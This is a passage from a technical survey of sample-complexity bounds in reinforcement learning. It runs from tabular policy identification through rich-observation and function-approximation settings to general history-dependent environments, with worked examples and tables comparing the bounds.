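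The closest upper bound they found is for PEDEL, an algorithm that Wagenmaker and Jamieson published in 2022. The bound's main term is at most 8H⁵ times the lower bound, plus 4H⁶/ε². With ten steps, the factor 8H⁵ is 800,000, but it does not grow with S or A. PEDEL also has to list every deterministic policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with S and H.

Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, found that both bounds are loose. In their example, two policies differ only in two rare states, which occur with probability of order ε. One policy acts correctly in the first rare state and the other in the second, so the better policy depends partly on which state occurs more often. The lower bound doesn't account for this because its proof treats only the rewards as unknown. For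 ε = 0.01, and without the factor log(1/δ), it gives at most about 15 episodes, whereas any algorithm needs at least 100. PEDEL's bound is of order 10,000 because it evaluates each policy separately, so what the policies have in common doesn't cancel out.

PERP, the algorithm of Narang and colleagues, evaluates one reference policy and then estimates only how the others differ from it. In this example, the main terms of its bound scale as 1/ε, like the true minimum, but the bound also contains a term of order 1/ε^(5/3), which would dominate here. PERP also still has to list all policies.

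In 2025, *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still named the optimisation problem inside the lower bound as the main obstacle to a truly optimal method. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, overcame it for exact identification when the best policy is unique. In each episode, their algorithm, PIPS, does the following:

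1. It computes the best policy for the observed frequencies and average rewards.
2. It draws random MDPs that are plausible given the data, until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal.
3. It explores where this challenger differs most from the estimated MDP, since data from there can rule the challenger out.

PIPS stops when a large number of draws produces no challenger. Each draw takes on the order of S²AH operations, and PIPS never lists the policies. As δ goes to zero, its expected number of episodes matches, including the constant, a lower bound that covers unknown transitions as well as rewards. In experiments, PIPS's lead over optimistic and other methods was largest in an environment adapted from Wagenmaker and colleagues, where acting well yields poor data. But the theorem gives no useful number for a moderate δ such as 0.05, and Kone and Jamieson leave open the optimal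 rates for ε above zero.

### Does the theory predict what happens in practice?

Deep reinforcement learning, which represents values or policies with neural networks, mostly explores at random. Random exploration takes exponentially long in the worst case, but it often works. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested which bounds predict when it works. They built complete transition tables for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on grid worlds. The largest have tens of millions of states, and episodes last between 10 and 200 steps.

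They then ran PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. The table compares several bounds with the number of steps PPO needed where it succeeded. The last column gives the median factor by which each bound's predictions were off.

| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation with PPO | Median factor |
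|---|---|---|
| Trying nearly all action sequences | 0.24 | 7 · 10^10 |
| Acting at random until every state-action pair has come up | 0.35 | 6 · 10^6 |
| Planning a few steps ahead and ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 10^5 |
| Optimistic exploration, SAH steps | 0.26 | 20 |
| Looking a few steps ahead, then acting at random | 0.81 | 31 |

The bound for optimistic exploration is usually about the right size, but it is a poor guide to which environments are harder. The last bound ranks environments by difficulty about as well as DQN's results do, and DQN's results have a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's.

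It comes from the surprising finding that, in 104 of the 155 environments, an agent acts optimally if it always chooses the action that would give the highest expected total reward if it then acted at random until the end of the episode. PPO succeeded in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. This takes about H²·A^k·m steps in total, or H²·A^L where L = k + log_A(m). An exhaustive search to depth L would take about the same number of steps. Laidlaw and colleagues call L the "effective horizon", but it is unrelated to 1/(1−γ).

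In a combination lock with 20 steps and 2 actions, random play after a correct first action succeeds about once in 2^19 attempts, or roughly 500,000. The agent therefore needs a huge m to notice the difference, and L is close to 20. If every correct action earned a reward, the agent could tell which first action is better from a few random continuations, and L would be small. Giving all those rewards at the end would not change this, because the agent compares only totals. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with 3 actions, L is at most 10.2. The bound is then about 2 · 10^8 steps, compared with 10^25 in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

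Random exploration thus suffices when its average results already point towards the best action, and many benchmarks have this property. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in the same environments they used to test the bound, and nobody can compute L without the full transition table. The bound was also less reliable at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards speeds up learning. Its correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the bound that ignores later rewards.

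A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness to the same environments by repeating the previous action with a 25 per cent chance at each step. In more than half of them, an agent could still achieve at least 95 per cent of the optimal return by always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. Their algorithm SQIRL, which explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead, found an optimal policy in 85 per cent of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

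He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the regularity always holds in environments where transitions are deterministic, no two paths lead to the same state, and the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end. The value of random play is then its probability of success, which is positive exactly when success is still possible. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value therefore never enters a dead end if it can avoid one. Solving a mathematics problem word by word has this structure, and language models trained with a method based on the result solved 8.2 percentage points more competition problems at the first attempt than models trained with existing methods.

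The corridor of 50 doors is also in this class, even though random play almost never succeeds in it. The theorem is about what can be determined from the values and does not establish how many samples are needed to estimate them. The method of He and colleagues avoids this difficulty by starting from a pre-trained language model, which is much better than chance at finding promising continuations.

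All these measures treat states as entries in a table. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained agents on the same MDP with different inputs, either a short list of numbers describing the state or an image of it. The difficulty varied greatly with the input, often more than with the underlying MDP. Suboptimality gaps and the time to travel between states were poor predictors of difficulty on their own, because they are the same for both inputs.

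## When there are too many states to count

The worst-case bounds for finite MDPs all grow with S, the number of states. A robot with a camera of 100 × 100 black-and-white pixels can receive 2^10,000 images, or about 10^3010, so it has to apply what it learns from one image to others. One way to make this possible is to give the agent a class Π of candidate policies, such as all those a certain neural network can represent. The agent then looks for a policy almost as good as the best one in Π.

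A policy class alone does not help enough. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that for some policy classes every algorithm needs at least order

min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε²

samples, even with a generative model, if the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Each term belongs to a simple learner:

- For |Π|/ε², the agent tries every policy for order 1/ε² episodes and keeps the one with the best average.
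- For SA/ε², apart from powers of H, it ignores Π and learns the environment as a finite MDP.
- For A^H/ε², it acts at random and judges each policy by the episodes in which all the random actions happened to agree with it. That is one episode in A^H. The same episodes serve for every policy, so |Π| enters only through its logarithm.

With 2 actions and 50 steps, A^H is about 10^15. A network with 1,000 eight-bit weights can represent up to 2^8000 policies, or about 10^2408, and the camera has even more states. Acting at random therefore needs the fewest episodes of these methods, about 10^17 for ε = 0.1. In classification, on the order of log|Π|/ε² examples are enough, which is about 550,000 here, ignoring constants. Classification needs far fewer because each labelled example can be used to test every classifier, while an episode tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions.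 In the hardest environments, only one of the 2^50 action sequences leads to the reward, and an agent that fails with one sequence learns nothing about the others.

Some large policy classes are easier. Suppose each policy in Π presses a red button in one particular state and a green button everywhere else. There may be a million such policies, but in any deterministic environment with 50 steps they reach at most 51 state-action pairs at any one step. Li calls the largest such number the spanning capacity of Π, and proves that it determines how many samples a learner with a generative model needs in the worst case. For some classes, an agent without a generative model needs a number of episodes that grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

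*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (Mou, Wen and Chen, 2020) uses a different measure of the policy class Π, its eluder dimension D. With a simulator, on the order of HD·(1/Δ² + 1/ε) samples are enough if Π contains the optimal policy and every other action that Π allows is worse by at least Δ. For 2^50 policies that each compute the parity of a different subset of 50 bits, D is only 50. But D is infinite for policies that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, which is the basic operation of many neural networks. Most other results therefore make assumptions about the environment or its value functions.

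### Merging states that behave alike

Sometimes a designer already knows that certain states are equivalent. For example, a square room with a charger in the centre looks the same after a quarter turn. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, study symmetries that change states and actions together but preserve all rewards and transition probabilities. They build a smaller MDP by merging all states that a symmetry can turn into one another, and an optimal policy for this MDP gives one for the original. Their upper bound is Dann and Brunskill's bound for episodic problems, applied to the smaller MDP.

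Their theorem divides the original bound by separate factors for states, actions and possible next states, which can overstate the gain. If the room has 10,000 positions and the robot can move in four directions, there are 40,000 state-action pairs. A quarter turn rotates the position and the direction together, so four pairs merge into one and 10,000 remain. Dividing by four for the positions and again for the directions would leave 2,500, as if the direction of travel did not matter. In general, n symmetries reduce the number of state-action pairs by at most a factor of n. The saving can still be large, since ten interchangeable boxes can swap places in about 3.6 million ways.

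Usually nobody knows in advance which states are equivalent. A robot in a building with ten rooms may receive millions of different images of each room, even though what happens next depends only on the room and the action. This is an example of a block MDP, in which a few hidden states determine the transitions and each observation can come from only one of them. If the robot knew which room each image showed, it would face a finite MDP with ten states.

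Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, give the agent N candidate value functions instead, one of which is Q*. Their algorithm LSVEE then needs order

MA²H⁶ · log N/ε³

episodes, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step. The number of possible images does not appear. They assume deterministic transitions, so the environment is a tree with A^H paths, many of which end in the same hidden state. LSVEE explores this tree, but it skips a path if all the surviving candidates predict the same average value at its end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also assume that the current observation is enough to predict the optimal value. Without that assumption, or without a class that contains Q*, the agent may again need order A^H/ε² episodes.

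### Transitions with a few ingredients

A state may also be a mixture of several hidden causes. Suppose a news site has a million articles, and a reader follows one of ten interests at each moment. The article on the screen and the site's recommendation determine the probability of each interest, and the interest alone determines which article the reader opens next. The transition probabilities then have the form

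P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)·μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)·μ_d(s′),

with d = 10. An environment with transitions of this form is a low-rank MDP. Every block MDP is one too, with d at most the number of hidden states.

If the agent knows the functions φ, and the rewards are also weighted sums of them, the environment is a linear MDP. For any value function V, the reward plus the average value of the next state is then

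Σ φ_i(s,a) · (θ_i + Σ μ_i(s′)·V(s′)),

where θ_i are the weights in the reward. This is again a weighted sum of the φ_i, so at each step of a backward sweep the agent needs to estimate only d weights, which it can do by least squares. Steier gives a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes for this approach with an optimistic bonus. On the scale of that bound, the total reward can reach H. With d = 10, H = 50 and ε equal to a tenth of the maximum, it gives 250 million episodes, however many articles there are.

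A weaker assumption is that Q*(s,a) is a weighted sum of d known features. The agent could solve for the d weights if it observed Q* at d suitable state-action pairs, but it observes rewards, not optimal values. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with d or with H, whichever gives the smaller number. This holds even with a simulator, and even if the agent only has to choose one good action in one given state.

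The construction relies on the fact that a space of d dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Each direction is the feature vector of one action, and the unknown weights point in the direction of one secret action. That action has a clearly higher value early in the episode, while all the others look almost the same. The agent can search through the exponentially many actions or try to infer the secret direction from the rewards at the end of the episode. But the gap in value between the secret action and the others shrinks at every step. If it shrank by a factor of four per step, it would be about 10^−12 after 20 steps, which is far too small to detect in random rewards.

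Only the final rewards are random in this construction. In a fully deterministic environment with linear Q*, an earlier algorithm acts suboptimally in at most d episodes, because a single trial reveals even a tiny gap exactly. The number of steps also matters. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) write that the theory is essentially complete for problems with one decision per round, such as choosing a news story for each visitor. They show that a class containing the right function is enough to turn ordinary prediction methods into efficient exploration in those problems, but not in problems with many steps.

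### Testing value functions and eliminating them

An additional assumption that does suffice concerns the errors of the candidate value functions. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, measure how well a candidate f agrees with itself from one step to the next. Its average Bellman error at step h is the expected value of

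f(x_h,a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1},a_{h+1}),

where x_h is the observation at step h. The agent follows some policy π until it reaches step h, and from then on takes the actions that f rates highest. For Q*, this error is zero whatever π is.

For each step h, these errors form a table with a row for each candidate f and a column for each policy π that some candidate recommends. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank among these tables. In the building with ten rooms, the average error is found by multiplying the probability that π leads to each room by the error of f there, then adding the results. Ten probabilities therefore describe each policy and ten errors describe each candidate, so M is at most 10. In a low-rank MDP, M is at most the rank of the transitions.

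The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, OLIVE, does the following:

1. Among the surviving candidates, it selects the one that predicts the highest value at the start of the episode, and plays the policy that this candidate recommends.
2. If the reward is close to the prediction, it returns this policy and stops.
3. Otherwise, it finds a step h at which the candidate's average Bellman error is large.
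4. It plays more episodes with the same policy, except that it takes a random action at step h. From these it estimates the error of every surviving candidate at that step, eliminates all candidates with a clear error, and returns to step 1.

In the corridor of 50 doors, there might be one candidate for each of the 2^50 possible codes, each predicting a reward of 1 for its own code. OLIVE tries one of these codes. Suppose it fails at the seventh door. Every candidate whose code has the same wrong button there predicted a value of 1 at that door, but the episode ended with no reward, so OLIVE eliminates them all. This removes half of the remaining candidates. After at most 50 eliminations, OLIVE has the right code.

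The optimistic choice in the first step is essential. A candidate that predicts zero everywhere can have no Bellman error if it always recommends an action without reward. An agent that followed such candidates could waste exponentially many episodes on them. OLIVE never eliminates Q*, so the prediction it tests is always at least V*. If the reward matches that prediction, the policy is optimal.

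The rank limits the number of rounds. Ignoring sampling error, a candidate that has survived earlier eliminations at step h has zero error under all the policies that OLIVE used for them. If it now has an error at step h under its own policy, the M numbers that describe this policy cannot be a combination of those for the earlier policies. There can be at most M such independent descriptions, so OLIVE eliminates at most M times per step and MH times in total. For M = 10 and H = 50, that is 500 rounds, regardless of the number of candidates. With sampling error, the bound is of order

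M²AH³ · log(N/δ)/ε²

episodes, for a total reward of at most 1.

With the constants from the proof, the number of episodes needed is still impractical. For 2 actions, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single elimination round takes about 640 billion episodes.

### Coverability

Some environments are easy to explore but have a high Bellman rank. Suppose the robot's images also show a television whose programme the robot cannot influence. Each combination of room and programme now counts as a separate hidden state, and the Bellman rank can become arbitrarily large even though the television has no effect on the task. The Bellman-Eluder dimension, a more general measure from *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021), can also become arbitrarily large.

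*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem with a concept from offline learning, where the recorded data must cover the situations that policies might encounter. The coverability C of an environment is the smallest number for which, at each step, some distribution gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it. Equivalently, C is the largest value, over all steps, of the sum of these highest probabilities across all pairs.

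Suppose the robot enters one of two rooms, each with two buttons, and sees one of a million equally likely images of that room. No policy has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a particular image and pressing a particular button. There are 4 million combinations of image and button, so C is at most 4, and a television doesn't raise that bound.

Xie and colleagues prove that GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm, needs order CH²·log N/ε² episodes, up to other logarithmic factors. GOLF resembles OLIVE but judges candidates by their squared errors on all the data so far, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. The agent doesn't need to know the covering distribution, which appears only in the proof. The proof treats a state-action pair as new until the policies so far have visited it often enough relative to its probability under this distribution. Errors on new pairs can contribute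 at most 2C to the regret at each step of the episode, however many pairs there are. GOLF detects errors on the other pairs from the data and eliminates the candidates responsible.

The table compares the bounds for 10 hidden states per step, 2 actions, 50 steps, a million candidate functions and ε = 0.1. The total reward is at most 1, and the figures leave out constants and all logarithms except log N.

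| Assumption | Algorithm | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random actions | A^H/ε² | 10^17 |
| Hidden states, deterministic transitions | LSVEE | MA²H⁶·log N/ε³ | 9 · 10^15 |
| Bellman rank M = 10 | OLIVE | M²AH³·log N/ε² | 3 · 10^10 |
| Coverability C = 20 and completeness | GOLF | CH²·log N/ε² | 7 · 10^7 |

GOLF has the smallest bound but also requires completeness, which means that for every candidate f, the class must contain the function that gives the reward plus the average value that f assigns to the best action in the next state. Li points out that, as a result, adding a single function to a complete class can make it incomplete. In 2022, Xie and colleagues left open whether an agent can do without completeness.

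Coverability helps only an agent that learns value functions. Li proves that an agent that has only a policy class may need exponentially many samples, even with a generative model and a small constant C. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that in offline learning, a complete class that contains Q* is not enough if the records cover the state space only partially. The learner may be unable to tell which policy is safe to use.

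### One measure for all classes

Each of these assumptions is sufficient, but none is necessary. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure that gives both upper and lower bounds for any class of environments. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) defines a version for PAC guarantees, which can be pictured as a game between the agent and an opponent. The game has a fixed reference environment and a small number r. The agent chooses two distributions over policies, q for exploring and p for its final policy. The opponent then chooses an environment from the class to make p lose as much as possible, but only from those where the data from an episode under q differ from the reference environment's data by at most r² on average.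 The difference is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. The coefficient is the agent's loss when both play optimally, for the least favourable reference environment.

In one example, a safe has N possible codes, and only the right one pays 1. In the reference environment, every code pays 1 with probability 1/N. For any p and q, there is a code that both almost never try. If the opponent makes that code the right one, the distribution of the data under q changes only by order 1/N, but p loses almost 1. The coefficient therefore stays close to 1 until r² falls to order 1/N. If each attempt also displayed the right code, a single attempt would distinguish all the environments, and the coefficient would be zero for small r.

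Foster and colleagues prove that after T episodes, no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss much below the coefficient at r = 1/√T. For the safe, the agent therefore needs on the order of N attempts, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an algorithm whose loss is at most about the coefficient at r = √(log N/T), where N is now the number of environments in the class. The upper bound on the number of episodes needed can therefore be log N times the lower bound. For a class of 2^8000 environments, that is a factor of about 5,500.

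The factor log N comes from having to estimate which environment is the true one. Methods that learn only value functions are designed to avoid it. According to *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025), the gap between the upper and lower bounds was still largely unresolved.

### Enough data, too much computation

An agent that needs few episodes may still need an impractical amount of computation. In the corridor, OLIVE needs about 50 rounds, but it must check 2^50 candidates if it goes through them one by one. Jiang and colleagues call the method intractable for the large classes that matter in practice, and LSVEE has the same problem. Linear MDPs are an exception, because least squares is fast to compute.

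When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model's earlier training can guide the search. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separately count the answers that a verifier has to grade and the answers that the algorithm draws from the model. The result depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the pretrained model. If the optimal policy almost always gives a particular proof that the pretrained model produces once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million.

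A common method, online DPO, grades only answers that the current model happens to produce. In the worst case, it needs about as many graded answers as the coverage coefficient, unless a strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model makes the task easier. A variant called XPO adds an exploration bonus and needs only order d²·log(1/δ)/ε² graded answers, where d is the number of features that describe an answer. This number doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to carry out XPO's optimisation efficiently.

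Foster and colleagues prove that better exploration can't remove the computational burden. Unless the penalty is strong, every algorithm that accesses the model by sampling must, in the worst case, draw about as many answers as the coverage coefficient. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many answers from the pretrained model and selects informative ones to grade. It grades few answers, and the number it draws is polynomial in the coefficient. Changing only the training objective, as XPO does, cannot achieve the same in polynomial time. All these results assume that training adjusts only a linear function of fixed features, roughly the last layer of a network, which simplifies how companies train language models.

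Exploring an answer piece by piece can reduce the computation further. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and the pretrained model has a 1/2 chance of generating each step correctly. It writes the whole proof once in 2^50 attempts on average, so the coefficient is about 10^15 for complete answers but 2 for single steps. Foster and colleagues show that the running time can depend on the single-step coefficient instead if the algorithm can return to unfinished answers and if the optimal value, including the penalty, is linear in known features.

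## Environments that may depend on the whole past

In most of the environments so far, the current state or observation contains everything the agent needs to act well. If an environment can depend on the whole past, the agent needs the full history. No history occurs twice, so the agent can no longer learn by counting what follows each one.

An agent can still test predictions even though its history never repeats. No two days have the same weather, but if a forecaster's daily figures for expected rain add up to 60 mm over a season in which 200 mm falls, the forecasts are probably wrong. Lattimore and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that knows the true environment is one of N candidates. Each candidate is fully specified, so the agent can calculate the expected reward of any policy under that candidate after any history.

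If the candidate environments are deterministic, a single wrong prediction rules out a candidate. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies agents that follow the best policy for whichever remaining candidate predicts the most reward. Suppose that rewards more than d steps away are negligible. If the chosen candidate's predictions hold for the next d steps, the agent earns at least the optimal value V*, apart from a small error. The agent can therefore make a mistake, meaning a step where it falls short of V* by more than that error, only within the d steps before a wrong prediction. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one of the N candidates and the true one always survives, so the agent makes at most (N−1)·d mistakes.

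When rewards are random, one low reward proves little. The agent has to add up prediction errors over many histories, all of them different.

### Testing candidates by their returns

The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), compares total discounted rewards, or returns, over stretches of d steps. The truncation formula given earlier sets d so that later rewards are worth at most ε/8. MERL repeats the following steps:

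1. It considers the optimal policy of each surviving candidate. Among these, it finds the policy and the two candidates whose predicted returns for the next d steps differ most.
2. If they differ by more than ε/4, MERL explores. It follows the policy for d steps and observes the actual return R. It adds (1−γ)·(prediction − R) to the error total of the candidate with the higher prediction, and (1−γ)·(R − prediction) to that of the other.
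3. If they differ by ε/4 or less, MERL exploits. It takes one action of the policy that is optimal for the first surviving candidate on its list.
4. It eliminates a candidate if its error total after n exploration phases is at least √(2n·log(n/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ.

MERL keeps separate totals for phases in which the two predictions differ by similar amounts. It checks a total only when n has grown by a fixed percentage since the last check.

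As an example, suppose an agent has two buttons, and the candidates are called Habit, Bonus and Balance. In Habit, the button that the agent has pressed more often so far pays 1 with probability 0.8, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2. In Balance it is the other way round, so the button pressed less often is the better one. Bonus is like Balance, except that the better button pays with probability 0.82. Ties count as "left pressed less often" in all three. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, d is about 44 steps, and the candidates predict these returns:

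| Candidate | Always press the less-used button | Always press the more-used button |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1.98 | 7.92 |
| Bonus | 8.12 | 1.98 |
| Balance | 7.92 | 1.98 |
| Largest difference | 6.14 | 5.94 |

Suppose Habit is the true environment. The largest difference is between Bonus and Habit, so MERL presses the less-used button for 44 steps. If the return is 2.5, MERL adds (8.12 − 2.5)/10 = 0.562 to the total for Bonus and (2.5 − 1.98)/10 = 0.052 to the total for Habit. The average return over many phases is 1.98, so the total for Bonus grows by about 0.614 per phase on average, while the total for Habit stays the same on average. With three candidates, MERL checks a total each time n has grown by about 17 per cent. If the returns stay close to their average, Bonus fails the check after 79 phases, when its total is 48.5 and the limit is 47.5.

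Habit and Balance remain. Their predictions differ by 5.94 under either policy, so MERL eliminates Balance after another 92 phases, whichever policy it follows. Only Habit is then left, and MERL exploits, having explored for about 7,500 steps. The first 79 phases also gave strong evidence against Balance, but MERL did not use it because it updates only the two candidates it has selected.

If Balance had been the true environment, MERL would have eliminated Habit and then stopped exploring, because Bonus and Balance differ by only 0.2, which is less than ε/4. The agent would never find out which of the two was true, but it wouldn't need to, because the same policy is optimal for both.

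### Why the number of mistakes is limited

The proof first shows that the true candidate probably survives. Its expected error in each phase is zero, whatever happened before, so its total error is a martingale whose steps are at most 1. By Azuma's inequality, the total reaches the limit after n phases with probability at most δ₁/n. If MERL checked after every phase, these probabilities would add up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. MERL instead checks only when n has grown by a fixed percentage, so they add up to at most 4√N·δ₁, and δ₁ is small enough to keep this well below δ.

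The number of exploration phases is also limited. While the true candidate remains, the true expected return lies between the two selected predictions, because they are the highest and lowest. These predictions differ by more than ε/4, so at least one is wrong by more than ε/8. The total for the candidate that made the wrong prediction grows by more than m = (1−γ)ε/8 on average. If this happened in every phase the candidate took part in, its total would pass the limit after about 1/m² phases, up to constants and logarithms.

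But the agent doesn't know which of the two predictions is wrong. A candidate may take part in many phases in which its prediction is right, and these raise its limit without raising its expected total. Suppose a candidate takes part in E phases and is clearly wrong in F of them. Its expected total is at least mF and its limit is of order √E, so it should fail once F²/E exceeds order 1/m². Now let T be the sum of E over all candidates, which is twice the number of phases. The sum of F is at least T/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

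Σ F²/E ≥ (Σ F)² / Σ E ≥ T/4,

so for at least one candidate F²/E is at least T/(4N). If T were much larger than N/m², that candidate would already have failed an earlier check. MERL therefore explores in at most order N/(ε²(1−γ)²) phases.

When MERL exploits, it follows a policy that is optimal for some surviving candidate ν. This policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment. The expected returns in ν and the true environment differ by at most ε/4, both for the truly optimal policy and for the one MERL follows. These two differences add up to at most ε/2, and ignoring rewards after d steps adds at most ε/8, so the return of MERL's policy is at most 5ε/8 below the optimum.

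The proof must also account for the rewards that MERL will lose when it next explores, because the policy loss includes these as well as the loss from the next action. If an exploiting agent is not ε-optimal, at least 3ε/8 of its loss must come from the chance of exploring within the next d steps. As in the proof for R-MAX, exploration cannot be likely on many occasions without happening, and the number of exploration phases is limited. MERL keeps separate totals because a phase in which the predictions differ more can lose more reward, but there are fewer such phases since each provides stronger evidence.

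Each exploration phase and each stretch of mistakes while exploiting lasts d steps, so the number of mistaken steps is of order

N / (ε²(1−γ)³),

up to logarithms. The number of possible histories does not appear. For the example with three candidates, the formula gives 3,000 mistaken steps. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, the theorem guarantees only that there will be no more than about 3 trillion.

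### No method can do much better

Lattimore and colleagues prove that no bound that holds for every class can improve on this one by more than logarithmic factors. In their example, the agent chooses among N actions. Each action leads with probability of about 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and otherwise to a state that gives none. The agent stays in whichever state it reaches for about one effective horizon. In candidate environment k, action k's probability of leading to the rewarding state is higher by about ε(1−γ), and the other actions all share the same probability.

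The better action raises the probability of reaching the rewarding state by about ε(1−γ). That state is worth up to 1/(1−γ), so the action is worth about ε more. Detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) trials, and trying one action gives no information about the others, which contributes a factor of N. If the agent also has to wait about 1/(1−γ) steps before each choice, its policy isn't ε-optimal at any step of a wait that ends in the wrong choice. Multiplying the three factors gives N/(ε²(1−γ)³). The candidates are ordinary MDPs with four states, so the difficulty doesn't come from long memory.

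Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, raised the lower bound by replacing a factor log(1/δ) with log(N/δ). In their time-dependent example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above or below 1/2. The better button changes once, at a time that differs between candidate environments. The agent has to retest the uncertain button in every period in which the change may have occurred, and all N tests have to be right.

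Their algorithm, BayesExp, matches this bound except for a factor log(1/(ε(1−γ))). It gives every candidate a weight, which it updates by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average of all the candidates. It then does the following:

1. It looks for a surviving candidate whose predictions for the next d steps differ from the average by more than ε(1−γ)/4 under some policy. It considers only policies that are optimal for a surviving candidate or for the average. The difference is the total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference in probabilities.
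2. If it finds one, it follows that policy for d steps. It adds each candidate's squared distance from the average to that candidate's total.
3. Otherwise it takes one action of the policy that is optimal for the average, and updates the totals for that step.
4. It eliminates candidates whose total exceeds log(4N/δ²).

This test works because Bayesian predictions approach the truth quickly. With probability at least 1−δ/2, the squared distances between the average and the true environment always sum to at most log(4N/δ²), so a candidate whose sum exceeds this limit is probably false. Every exploration phase adds at least ε²(1−γ)²/16 to some candidate's sum, so the number of phases is limited regardless of chance.

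BayesExp corrects two weaknesses of MERL. It tests all candidates in each phase, and it uses the probabilities of observations as well as rewards. For Habit, Bonus and Balance, its theorem allows about 48 million mistaken steps instead of 3 trillion.

BayesExp can also adapt to an easy class of environments. Suppose only the next reward matters and the agent has ten buttons. One gives a reward with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which is best. With δ = 0.05, BayesExp makes at most about 1,870 mistakes, even if ε is tiny.

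Sunehag and Hutter (2015) point out in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that deliberate exploration can waste reward. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent has no reason to try the first, even though its value is more uncertain. MERL and BayesExp avoid the most obvious waste because they try only policies that would be optimal in some environment they still consider possible. Sunehag and Hutter prefer optimistic agents, which never explore merely to reduce uncertainty. For random environments, however, they prove only that such agents eventually become near-optimal, without a finite bound.

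All these methods require an enormous amount of computation. Even if a candidate's next-step probabilities are available instantly, finding its optimal policy takes, in general, time exponential in the horizon. With two buttons and two possible rewards, there are 4^44, or about 10^26, continuations of 44 steps. The example was easy only because the best button at each step was obvious.

### Covering an infinite class

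A class with infinitely many environments can still be manageable if many of them are nearly the same. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. An ε-ball contains all environments within distance ε of its centre. If N such balls cover the class, a modified version of MERL keeps a total for each ball instead of each environment. In each phase it uses the error of the environment in the ball that best fits the result, and it eliminates whole balls. The earlier mistake bound then holds with N as the number of balls, but it counts only steps with a loss above 2ε.

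Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability p. At γ = 0.9, pressing it forever has an expected value of 10p. With ε = 1, each ball covers a range of 0.2 in p, so five balls cover all possibilities. Two independent buttons require 25 balls, and ten require about 10 million. The bound for MERL is proportional to the number of balls, although the agent could just estimate ten probabilities.

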